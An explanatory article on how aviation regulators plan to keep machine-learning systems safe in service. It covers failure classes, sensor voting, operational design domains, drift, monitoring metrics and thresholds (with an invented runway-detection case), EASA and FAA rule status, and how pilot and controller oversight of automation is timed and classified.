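# Continuous validation and redundant human oversight of AI in aviation

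## How aircraft systems are made reliable, and what changes when a part is learned from data

Aviation regulators propose to keep artificial intelligence (AI) reliable in service through continuous validation and human oversight. Continuous validation means repeatedly checking, during service, that an approved system still performs as required and that the assumptions behind its approval still hold. Human oversight means that a person, usually a pilot or an air traffic controller, watches an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. The oversight is redundant if an airline or a control centre assigns two or more people to check the same thing, so that one may catch what another misses. These measures add to the safety engineering methods that aviation developed for hydraulics, wiring and hand-written software, which are poorly suited to machine learning.

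### Failure classes and assurance levels

A safety assessment starts with engineers asking what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or gave wrong results. They classify each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. For large transport aeroplanes, certification rule 25.1309, which has European and American versions, requires failures with worse effects to be less likely. Guidance to the rule gives numerical values for how unlikely they must be.

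| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller margins, heavy extra workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too stretched to work accurately, serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million | B |
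| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion | A |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of unbroken flight, far more than any test programme could fly. Regulators derived the figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and system failures accounted for roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aeroplane as a whole. It is more than an aspiration, since fatal accident rates across roughly forty million commercial flights a year come within one to two orders of magnitude of it, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability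 for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at random, which software does not do. A programming error produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions recur, so the risk depends on how often they recur. Aviation therefore controls how developers build software instead of setting a failure rate for it. Each component has an assurance level, based on how severe the effects of its failure could be, that determines how rigorous the development evidence must be. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to one of those requirements, and test against them. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every branch of every decision, and at level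 A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no requirements-based test reaches is suspect because it may do something the requirements don't call for.

### Three sensors and a voter

Even a carefully developed sensor can break, so designers install several and a means of choosing between their readings. If three airspeed sensors read 250, 252 and 180 knots, a voter, which is a small piece of software or circuitry, passes the middle value, 250, to the autopilot. The autopilot doesn't receive the false reading of 180, even before the fault is detected. The voter also compares each sensor with the middle value. If one stays outside a set tolerance for longer than a set time, the voter excludes that sensor and alerts the crew. The time limit prevents a gust or a spike of electrical noise from triggering an exclusion.

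If the two remaining sensors later disagree, the voter has no majority, so a typical design switches off the automatic function and leaves the pilots to work out which reading to believe. Many redundant systems that contain no AI therefore rely on a person as their last element.

Voting works only if the sensors fail for separate reasons. When ice blocks two of the three probes in the same way, their false readings agree and the voter excludes the correct one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Identical copies of a program are fully exposed to it because they make the same mistake on the same input.

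### Why a neural network strains the scheme

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters are set by training on examples. In a neural network these parameters, called weights, can number in the millions. Valentin and colleagues studied a neural network for camera-based landing. The network receives an image taken on approach and marks four points on the runway. A computer can then calculate the aircraft's position from these points and the runway's known dimensions. Several kilometres out, the runway may be fewer than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres. Designers want a learned model for this task because no engineer could write out the rules for recognising the corner of a runway from a few grey pixels in haze. Training finds a workable rule, but that rule is spread across the network's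 weights.

The usual evidence of reliability is much weaker for a part learned from data. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from helicopter and avionics manufacturers, explains why. A reviewer can trace a line of code to a requirement, but an individual weight has no meaning that can be traced. Test coverage is even less useful, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, so the measure no longer separates thorough testing from careless testing. The paper adds that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, since the model responds consistently to similar inputs; the difficulty is with dissimilar ones.

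That leaves testing on examples held back from training, which Valentin and colleagues argue is not enough on its own. Good results on a finite test set may be weak evidence of how a network will handle inputs the set does not cover. They also do not show whether the network relies on the geometry of the runway or on incidental features such as haze, lighting or colour. If the training and test images both came from one simulator, a network could rely on that simulator's colour palette and still score well, then fail over a real airfield.

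Developers therefore have to state where their test results apply. In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term operational design domain (ODD) for the operating conditions under which a machine-learning component is designed to work. For a landing camera, these might include visibility, sun angle, distance and the slope of the approach. EASA asks that the ODD cover the limits of each condition, how values are distributed within those limits, and how one condition depends on another. For example, the permitted distance might shrink as visibility falls.

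An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data developers used to train and test the model, but it can still fall within the ODD. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that satisfies every parameter stated in the ODD but would fall outside it if developers had included another parameter they overlooked. For example, if the ODD specified visibility and light but not ground cover, an image of a runway under fresh snow would pass a check against the stated limits even though the training and test data contained nothing like it.

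Drift is a change over time, either in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A camera lens that slowly yellows changes the inputs. A change in the relation is harder to notice. If airlines adopt a slower climb to save fuel, a model that predicts how fast airliners climb may receive the same flight plans as before, but it will still predict the old, faster climb.

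Regulators have responded to these weaknesses partly by limiting where machine learning can be used. For supervised models, which train on examples with known correct answers, EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning components fall below levels A and B. In practice this keeps them out of functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. For unsupervised models, which train on unlabelled data, the highest level accepted is D. In conventional design, engineers may sometimes develop two independent components to a lower level than the function they share, because both would have to fail together. EASA does not allow this reduction for machine-learning components. The first edition of a joint European and American industry standard, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in draft, likewise covers only levels C and D, and the working group had not agreed on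 guidance for A or B.

### Continuous validation on three time scales

Approval rests on data about conditions that may not last, so some checking has to continue afterwards. At the shortest time scale, software called a runtime monitor can assess individual outputs in flight by checking the model's inputs, its internal state or the outputs themselves. For the landing camera, one monitor might test whether the image falls within the ODD, and another whether the four marked points could belong to a real runway seen from any plausible position. Valentin and colleagues also propose checking the network's internal state to establish whether it has found enough runway features to support an answer. If a check fails, the system can discard the output before anyone acts on it.

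Other faults appear only across a fleet, over weeks or months. A single missed aircraft may be insignificant, but if the miss rate doubles between spring and autumn, something has changed. To detect such a change, operators must record what the model received and produced, then compare its output with what was actually there. EASA calls this work continuous safety assessment, meaning the collection and analysis of in-service data to confirm that a system remains safe. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect degraded performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

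The longest cycle begins when a developer changes the model. A conventional software update changes specific lines, and engineers can often limit their re-examination to what those lines affect. Retraining may change every weight at once, so a model that improves on average can get worse at one airport or in one kind of light. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining on new operational data can improve performance but also raise new certification questions. Moving an unchanged model to different computing hardware also calls for an analysis of which evidence still holds because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues put it, prior certification does not carry over automatically.

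Continuous validation normally concerns a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change in operation. Developers train any update offline and submit it as a change. In continuous (or online) learning, by contrast, data acquired in operation changes the parameters while the system is in use. Approval evidence applies to a particular set of weights, so if each aircraft adjusted its own weights, the evidence would soon no longer apply to any of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" from "learning" AI for this reason and will begin with learned AI. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rules prevent adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems for now.

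### The person as a check

Human oversight adds a check whose errors may differ from the machine's. A pilot looking out of the window does not depend on the data used to train a camera-based system. But how closely the pilot checks the system depends on its record. Automation complacency occurs when a person checks an automated system too little because they expect it to work. Automation bias is the tendency, despite contrary information, to follow an automated recommendation or to miss a problem the system did not flag. For example, a crew might accept a suggested altitude although the weather radar shows a storm there. EASA acknowledges that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that a human "in the loop" also needs a workable role, training, and the means to override the system and recover.

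EASA also classifies AI by the extent of the human role. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system may make decisions and act on them, while the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system acts with limited or no real-time human involvement.

### AI in aviation in late 2026

Much of the advanced automation now reaching cockpits is not known to use machine learning. Garmin Emergency Autoland can choose an airport and land the aircraft if the pilot can no longer fly. AVweb's *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification* reports that American, European and Brazilian authorities have approved it on a light jet. Brazil has also certified an automatic take-off system for Embraer's E195-E2 airliner, which AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* describes only as software-based.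 Neither approval is evidence that a regulator has accepted a neural network in control of an aircraft.

Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that AI already supports many commercial aviation operations but has yet to move beyond decision support into safety-critical roles. Some of these tools may never need formal qualification, because EASA considers it unnecessary if a tool's outputs are fully and independently verified.

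The clearest regulatory step in the cockpit involves a small neural network, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a calculation that needed far more computing power. The company chose this function because its failure would matter little. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA and the company agreed on a means of compliance, meaning the evidence that would satisfy the rules. This agreement does not itself approve the product or show how it performs in service.

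European approvals have been expected for some time, but none of the reports cited here records one. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the Swiss company Daedalean anticipated approval by early 2025 for a camera system that helps a lone pilot in a light aircraft spot other traffic. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be runway-overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, spoke of a traffic-detection system "potentially certified early in 2026", and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* still carried that forecast in June 2026.

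Vision-based landing is still in trials and research. Daedalean has tested landing guidance in a small jet, displayed on a cockpit tablet. The company lists a 140-page FAA report from 2022 as the main outcome of its joint research with the agency on the subject. The network that Valentin and colleagues examined was trained on images from simulators and satellites.

EASA has tested its guidance by applying parts of it to several use cases in air traffic control and maintenance. One model predicts climb and descent rates so that controllers can better foresee where aircraft will be, and another application helps space arriving aircraft by time. In maintenance, one model would schedule corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has been used, and others would look for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic or thermal images. Developers are also showing more ambitious cockpit aids. FOR-DEC AI, which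 organises information and compares options for a crew facing a decision, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's conference in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Its maker says the pilot still makes the decision.

The European rules that would govern such products are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published a general set for systems that assist people or work with them. A second set is to adapt these requirements to individual branches of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

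## What regulators require after an AI system enters service

The European proposals build on duties that aircraft designers already have. Part 21, the EU regulation on design and production approvals, requires a company with an approved design to collect and analyse reports of failures and defects, including those in neural networks. The company must investigate any that might make the aircraft unsafe and report them to the authority. If the authority finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order for everyone who operates the aircraft to carry out a specified remedy by a deadline.

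These rules work best when someone notices a problem. A network affected by drift may give slightly worse answers on thousands of flights without causing any event that a pilot or mechanic would report. The European rules for air traffic services go further by requiring a provider that changes its equipment to specify in advance what it will monitor to show that the service remains safe. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for something similar in almost every branch of aviation, through objectives SA-02 and SA-03.

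### What to record and when to act

Under Objective SA-02, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should identify which data to record for the continuous safety assessment. The records should reveal events and slow declines in performance that reduce safety margins, and show whether the design assumptions still hold, especially those about the ODD. For example, if designers assumed rain on one approach in fifty and the fleet now encounters it on one in five, the records should show the difference. The applicant must also protect the integrity of the data, since a corrupted record could hide a fault.

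Under Objective SA-03, the applicant should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before service begins. One possible metric is the share of approaches on which a network fails to find the runway. The target is the value the designers expect, the threshold is the value at which they must act, and the evaluation period is how long they gather data before comparing the measured value with both. EASA wants the data to cover near misses as well as accidents, and to be detailed enough for engineers to find the cause of a problem. It expects companies to measure any loss of safety margin by repeating the original safety assessment with data from service.

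For aircraft, EASA suggests treating these reviews like certification maintenance requirements, which are compulsory scheduled checks that designers introduce when a fault could otherwise stay hidden, for example in a backup valve that rarely operates. A monthly review of a network's errors could become compulsory in the same way. EASA says that specific guidance for other branches of aviation has yet to be developed. It also warns that an AI system's protection against cyberattack may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, which is another reason for companies to keep checking.

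### An invented example

The following case is invented. A manufacturer has approval for a network that marks the corners of a runway in camera images to help pilots, who still fly the approach themselves. Under SA-02, the manufacturer records a sample of images from each approach, the points the network marked, the runtime monitor's output, the aircraft's position and attitude, the weather, the sun angle and the version of the network. It also records each time a pilot switches the guidance off.

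Under SA-03, the manufacturer tracks approaches with an "unflagged error", in which the network badly misplaced a corner and the monitor did not flag it. Tests before approval found 2 such approaches per 1,000, so that rate is the target. The threshold is 4 per 1,000 and the evaluation period is one month. The fleet makes 5,000 approaches a month, so the manufacturer expects about 10 unflagged errors and acts if there are 20.

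The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count of independent rare events when their average is known, so it can be used to evaluate this threshold. If the network still performs as it did in the tests, the chance of 20 or more errors in a month is about 0.35%, or roughly one false alarm every 24 years. If the true error rate has doubled, the chance of reaching the threshold in a given month is only 53%, so the manufacturer may need two or three months to notice. The same threshold, though reasonable for the large fleet, is nearly useless for one a tenth of the size, where the manufacturer would expect one error a month, act at two, and get a false alarm about one month in four.

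In November the count is 23. Engineers rule out faulty cameras and mistakes in the reference data, then sort the errors by condition and find that 17 occurred on wet runways with the sun low. The test data contained wet runways and low sun, but rarely together. Two airlines have since started winter flights to northern coastal airports, where the combination is common. Every approach was within the ODD's stated limits, but the assumption about how often those conditions coincide was wrong.

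The manufacturer reports a potential unsafe condition and proposes a ban on using the guidance on wet runways in low sun. The authority makes the ban compulsory through an airworthiness directive. Meanwhile, engineers collect and label images of these conditions, set aside those from several airports for testing, and retrain the network on the ground. The first retrained version corrects the fault but misses more snow-covered runways, so the engineers reject it. The second passes the old and new tests. The manufacturer updates its safety assessment, tests the network on the aircraft's computer and applies for approval of a design change.

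The authority approves the change five months after the breach, and the ban then ends for aircraft with the new version. The manufacturer restarts the error count for those aircraft, because errors made with the old weights are a poor guide to how the new weights will perform.

### Limits on learning and criticality

For those five months, every aircraft in the example carried a network with a known fault, and the ban was the only protection. A network that learned during operation might have adapted within days, but nobody would have tested the result. EASA bars learning in operation for now and accepts the delay this causes.

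EASA is initially keeping machine learning out of assurance levels A and B because there is little operational experience with its guidance and no accepted means of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It will revisit the limit once it has more experience with machine learning. That experience would have to come from functions at levels C and D, where errors have less serious consequences. Several years of altitude advice at level D could show whether companies can run the monitoring, but not that a network fails less than once in ten million hours, as a hazardous failure condition would require.

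### What the newer drafts change

EASA proposed its general rules in November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first formal rulemaking text on AI. EASA describes the NPA as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. Issue 02 of the concept paper covers only machine learning, whereas staff at the training company CAE told Halldale that the NPA's requirements do not depend on the technology used. The NPA's in-service duties are close to those in SA-02 and SA-03. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations.

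EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical the systems can be, but did not specify the limit. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unsigned article on the drone-pilot website 120magl, reports that the proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right and complete, the proposal is more permissive than Issue 02, because it could allow some systems whose failure could be hazardous.

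Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the NPA as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations the task is meant to amend, from pilot licensing to air traffic management and aerodromes. EASA planned a second proposal, covering the individual branches of aviation, for 2026. EASA's list of its recent AI work for a September 2026 conference included the first proposal but not the second.

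Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released in June 2026, extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. Developers can complete the reinforcement learning trials in a simulator before approval, so including this technique need not mean that a system learns in flight. EASA mentioned no change to SA-02 or SA-03 in its announcement. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA still called the document a proposed issue in September.

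Records from service would matter more for the Level 3 systems that Issue 03 also covers, because the records would have to reveal errors that a pilot on board might otherwise have reported. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approval of Level 2 systems, or of the less autonomous type of Level 3 system, before 2035.

### The American roadmap and the joint standard

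The US counterpart is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. According to The Air Current, the agency released it quietly at a meeting of specialists on 24 July 2024. The FAA plans periodic updates but does not appear to have released any version after Version I. The roadmap's first principle is to apply existing safety requirements and methods to AI except where they prove inadequate. It also holds the designer responsible for the system's performance and warns that describing AI as a colleague obscures that responsibility.

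The roadmap assigns monitoring of learned AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, to the aircraft's continuous operational safety programme, the existing American process for finding and correcting in-service faults. In a passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the FAA allows designers to record operational data and use it for further training, but requires safety assurance for each new version. The invented case would therefore proceed in much the same way in the United States. The main difference is that EASA asks for AI-specific metrics and thresholds before service begins, while the FAA passage relies on the general programme.

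The FAA acknowledges in the roadmap that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June 2026 on work that ended in September 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Industry hopes to supply much of the missing method through a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on it since 2019 and has not yet published it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The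 working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026 and supporting information due six months later.

The draft standard covers only supervised models trained offline. The highest assurance level it allows for airborne systems matches EASA's, but ground systems, such as those for air traffic control, use other scales. The draft allows software assurance level 2 on one of these scales and assurance level 3 on another, while EASA initially excludes both. EASA could therefore refuse an application for a ground system that follows the standard.

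In its slides, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. EASA instead bases its objectives on the assumption that safety margins can shrink gradually. The two views are compatible if a model becomes incorrect when it crosses a threshold, but whether the model stays qualified then depends mostly on where that threshold is set.

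### Which requirements are binding

A concept paper has no legal force of its own, but EASA can apply the paper's objectives to a particular project through a special condition. This is a requirement that a regulator adds when existing specifications do not cover a novel feature. EASA wrote one for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after it received proposals to include a neural network. It requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper.

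| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Part 21 and the EU regulation on air traffic services | In force | Binding, whether or not a system contains AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | In force since August 2024, with obligations phased in | Amends aviation's framework law so that new aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements |
| Special condition on machine learning | Final since April 2022 | Binding on a project to which EASA applies it |
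| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None until adopted |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposal | None; guidance once final |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Voluntary; regulators may later accept it as a way to show compliance |
| FAA roadmap | Version I | Statement of plans |

The law requires unsafe conditions to be investigated and reported, but the general duty to set AI-specific metrics and thresholds is still a proposal.

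### Choosing thresholds

Engineers can set some of these thresholds with ordinary statistics, balancing false alarms against delay, if tests provide a baseline and the correct answer becomes available later, as in the invented example. They can also set limits on simple inputs. EASA considers it relatively simple to check whether a small set of numbers or categories lies within the ODD, but much more complicated for images.

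Working out what a threshold means for safety is harder. In the method EASA outlines, the applicant measures the model's error on the data used to develop it, adds an estimate of how much worse the model will do on new data (the generalisation gap), and converts the total into a probability of failure. EASA cautions that such errors are averages. A network that errs on 2 approaches per 1,000 overall might make all its errors at one airport that receives 2% of the flights, where it would get one approach in ten wrong. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

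Serious failures are too rare to count directly. The limit for major failures is one in 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a month would have one every ten months on average. A company would have to monitor milder, more frequent errors and assume that serious failures rise in proportion to them. It would need evidence from service to support that assumption.

Thresholds for input drift raise a similar problem. Software can measure how far this month's images differ from the training images, but the size of the difference may be a poor guide to the danger. A new terminal building could change thousands of images without affecting the network, while a faint change in the runway markings could mislead it. Laboratory tests can determine how often a detector picks up a shift, but a designer still has to decide how much shift the aircraft can tolerate.

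Even the evaluation period lacks a firm basis. Engineers can use the failure rate of a backup valve to decide how often to inspect it, but they have no comparable figure for how quickly airports, cameras or traffic will come to differ from a training set. EASA expects best practice to emerge from experience in service, so the first companies to gain approval would have to choose their thresholds before best practice exists.

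### Who labels the data

Counting a network's errors requires knowing the correct answers. Neither SA-02 nor SA-03 makes anyone responsible for determining them, and the difficulty of doing so depends on the function. For a model that predicts how fast an airliner will climb, radar provides the actual climb rate a few minutes later. The Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude should also be easy to check, because a computer on the ground could run the slower calculation that the network replaced.

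Runway detection is harder. Software can use the surveyed coordinates of the runway's corners and the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to calculate where the corners should appear in an image. But a runway 45 metres wide, seen from 5 kilometres, spans only about half a degree. If it is ten pixels wide in the image, each pixel covers about a twentieth of a degree. An error of a tenth of a degree in the aircraft's recorded heading would then move the calculated corners by about two pixels, which may be as large as the errors the company wants to find.

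People could label the images by hand, but the hypothetical fleet would produce 50,000 a month even if it stored only ten per approach. Labelling a random tenth of the approaches would reduce the work to 5,000 images, but it would also reduce the expected number of unflagged errors in the sample from ten to one, with the same loss of statistical power as in the small fleet. Labelling only the approaches that pilots had complained about or the monitor had flagged would miss many of the errors the metric is supposed to count.

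Some errors by a system that detects other aircraft may leave no usable trace. If the pilot and the network both miss a glider without a transponder, the stored video may be the only record that it was there. To find the error, somebody would have to search the video for aircraft that nobody had reported.

Access to the data is also in dispute. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that companies should use data generated by pilots only with their specific collective consent, and that the data needs protection from punitive and commercial use. In the invented example, a record of each time a pilot switched off the guidance would show how the pilot acted as well as how the network performed. Without an agreement on how such records may be used, the manufacturer could lose one of its few ways of learning that a person had noticed an error.

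Researchers are still working on the preliminary steps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, argues that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the ODD and proposes a way to do so. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a methodology for continuous safety assurance across a system's life cycle. Together with the rules and drafts, this work shows what companies would have to do. Only records from networks in service can show whether a threshold would detect a failing network in time, and very few such records are public.

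## How human intervention is designed in

Continuous validation may take months to reveal a fault. Until then, pilots and controllers have to deal with each error as it occurs, sometimes within seconds. Designers who rely on this intervention plan it as a series of steps, each of which takes part of the available time.

### From fault to recovery

The chain starts when a fault has an effect that someone could detect. A network may misplace the runway in an image several seconds before the aircraft strays from its path, and until then the pilots may have nothing to see. The cue that follows may be an alert from a runtime monitor or an ordinary sign such as a high rate of descent. A pilot has to notice the cue, work out what it means, decide what to do and act. The aircraft then has to respond, which can take longer than any of the human steps because jet engines need several seconds to go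 from low to high thrust.

Certification rules for large aeroplanes grade alerts by how quickly the crew must act. A warning requires the crew to notice and act immediately, while a caution requires them to notice immediately and act later. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example as a light and a sound, so that a pilot who is looking elsewhere may still notice.

In this invented example of a time budget, an autopilot is following guidance from a network that detects runways. At 500 feet above the ground, the network starts to place the runway too close, and the aircraft descends at 20 feet per second instead of about 12. The designers want the descent stopped by 100 feet, which leaves 20 seconds. For simplicity, the heights are calculated as if the aircraft descends at 20 feet per second until the recovery is complete.

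| Step (seconds) | Clear alert | No alert | Confusing alert | Alert that always means "go around" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault has a detectable effect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The alert sounds | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| The pilot notices | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| The pilot diagnoses | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| The pilot decides | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The pilot acts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The aircraft responds | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
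| **Total** | **18** | **22** | **23** | **14** |
| **Height at recovery (feet)** | **140** | **60** | **40** | **220** |

The crew has two seconds to spare when the alert is clear. If the alert is missing or hard to interpret, the pilot recovers too low even after doing everything correctly. Acting takes only one second, so a faster reaction at the controls would hardly help. The designers would gain more from an earlier alert or a simpler diagnosis.

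In the last column, the crew has a standing instruction to abandon the approach whenever the alert sounds and to investigate afterwards. Airlines train crews to respond to ground proximity warnings in much the same way. But every false alarm then causes an unnecessary go-around, and crews that have flown several may start to doubt the alert.

### A second pilot and a controller

Two pilots share this work on an airliner. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the flight path, the instruments and the other pilot's actions, and usually handles the radio and reads the checklists. The roles do not depend on rank, and captains and first officers commonly swap them between flights. When the autopilot is on, the pilot flying also spends most of the time supervising it, so both pilots are monitoring the same system.

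If the aircraft descends too fast, the pilot monitoring calls out "sink rate" and the pilot flying corrects it. If the pilot flying does not respond, the pilot monitoring repeats the call and, under many airlines' procedures, then takes control. These calls also take time. Suppose, in the invented case without an alert, the pilot monitoring notices the descent after three seconds instead of seven, but needs two more to make the call and get the other pilot's attention. The total falls from 22 seconds to 20, which is just enough to recover at 100 feet but leaves no time for a second call.

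The two pilots are also not fully independent, which exposes them to the human equivalent of a common-cause failure. They generally rely on the same sensors, hear the same alerts and have had the same training, so a misleading display can lead both to the same wrong conclusion.

Air traffic controllers provide a check from outside the aircraft. They listen to pilots read back instructions, which can expose a misheard altitude before the aircraft climbs or descends. They also follow the aircraft on radar, often with software that warns of low altitude or a conflict with other traffic. But the altitude on a controller's screen usually comes from the aircraft's own transponder, so a false pressure reading can mislead both the controller and the crew.

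A controller can't operate the flight controls and has to act through the pilot. A typical approach radar updates every few seconds, after which the controller has to notice the problem and find a gap on the radio, and the pilot has to understand the message. In the invented case, this could easily use up all 20 seconds. Controllers are more useful against slow errors, such as a climb towards an altitude that another aircraft will reach in two minutes. If the AI is advising the controller instead, the pilots become the outside check.

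### What manufacturers may assume about pilots

Certification rules and system designs allow for the time pilots take to react. When manufacturers calculate how much runway an airliner needs to abandon a take-off, for example, they must add the distance it covers in two seconds at the decision speed, the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop the aircraft. At 150 knots, this adds about 150 metres. In tests of autopilot faults, a test pilot recognises the fault and then waits before taking over, typically for three seconds in cruise and one second on approach. The designers of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, assumed that a pilot would start to follow its first instruction within five seconds.

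For failures in general, rule 25.1309 requires the aircraft to give its crew the information they need to correct an unsafe condition. Under the guidance to the rule, a manufacturer may count on the crew to correct a failure if they will recognise the indication and can act in the time available without excessive workload or exceptional skill. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists judge whether these conditions are met. If so, the European guidance lets the manufacturer set the probability of the correct action at one, on the grounds that numerical estimates of crew error are not yet feasible. If not, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

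This assumption can change the class of a failure. Suppose a network's error would be hazardous if nobody corrected it, but only major if the crew took over. If the manufacturer can count on the crew, it may treat the error as major. The error may then occur once in 100,000 flight hours instead of once in 10 million, and the software needs assurance level C instead of B. EASA does not yet accept machine learning at level B, so the network might be allowed to fly only if the manufacturer can count on the crew.

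If the network errs once in 100,000 hours and crews miss one error in 50, the hazardous outcome would occur once in 5 million hours, twice as often as the limit allows. To meet the limit, crews would have to catch at least 99% of the errors, which can be compared with the detection rates researchers have measured in laboratories.

The guidance is stricter about hardware than about crew responses. EASA notes in its 2024 concept paper that data on component failure rates are often imprecise, and that engineers must allow for this uncertainty without compromising safety. Treating a crew's response as certain makes no such allowance. Assigning the crew an arbitrary error rate would be no more accurate, so much depends on the specialists' judgement about the crew. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the assumptions about how pilots would respond to a flight-control fault proved wrong.

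For machine learning, EASA wants applicants to put such assumptions in writing. They should identify each user's role, responsibilities, and assumed training and skills, and describe how people will work with the system when it is not performing as expected. The safety assessment then has to define and validate its assumptions. In-service records could provide a further check. For example, if the manufacturer of the landing network assumed that pilots would take over within eight seconds of an alert, it could measure how long they actually take.

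### EASA's levels by who decides and who can override

An AI system can take over any part of this chain. EASA bases its classification on a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides human information processing into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. These stages roughly match the chain's noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting. EASA then asks how much authority the user keeps, and defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

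| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | User's authority and power to override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers, organises or predicts information | The user | Full; can ignore the output | Sorting incoming information by importance |
| 1B | Suggests options | The user | Full; can reject any suggestion | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically, and may decide under the user's direction | The user, or the AI if the user can check every decision | Full; can override at any time | Continuing an automatic landing or going around |
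| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence | The user and the AI | Partial; can intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts | The AI | Limited; can override when an alert shows that safety requires it | A fleet of drones, one of which the operator can stop after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts | The AI | None; no user takes part | – |

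As AVweb describes it, the decision aid FOR-DEC AI would fit Level 1B.

At Level 1, the user oversees the AI by judging its information or advice before using it. If the AI gives no answer, the user can still decide without it, as long as they still have the necessary information and skills. At Level 2A, the user also has to watch what the system does. For example, a pilot could order a go-around to override the AI's decision to continue an automatic landing.

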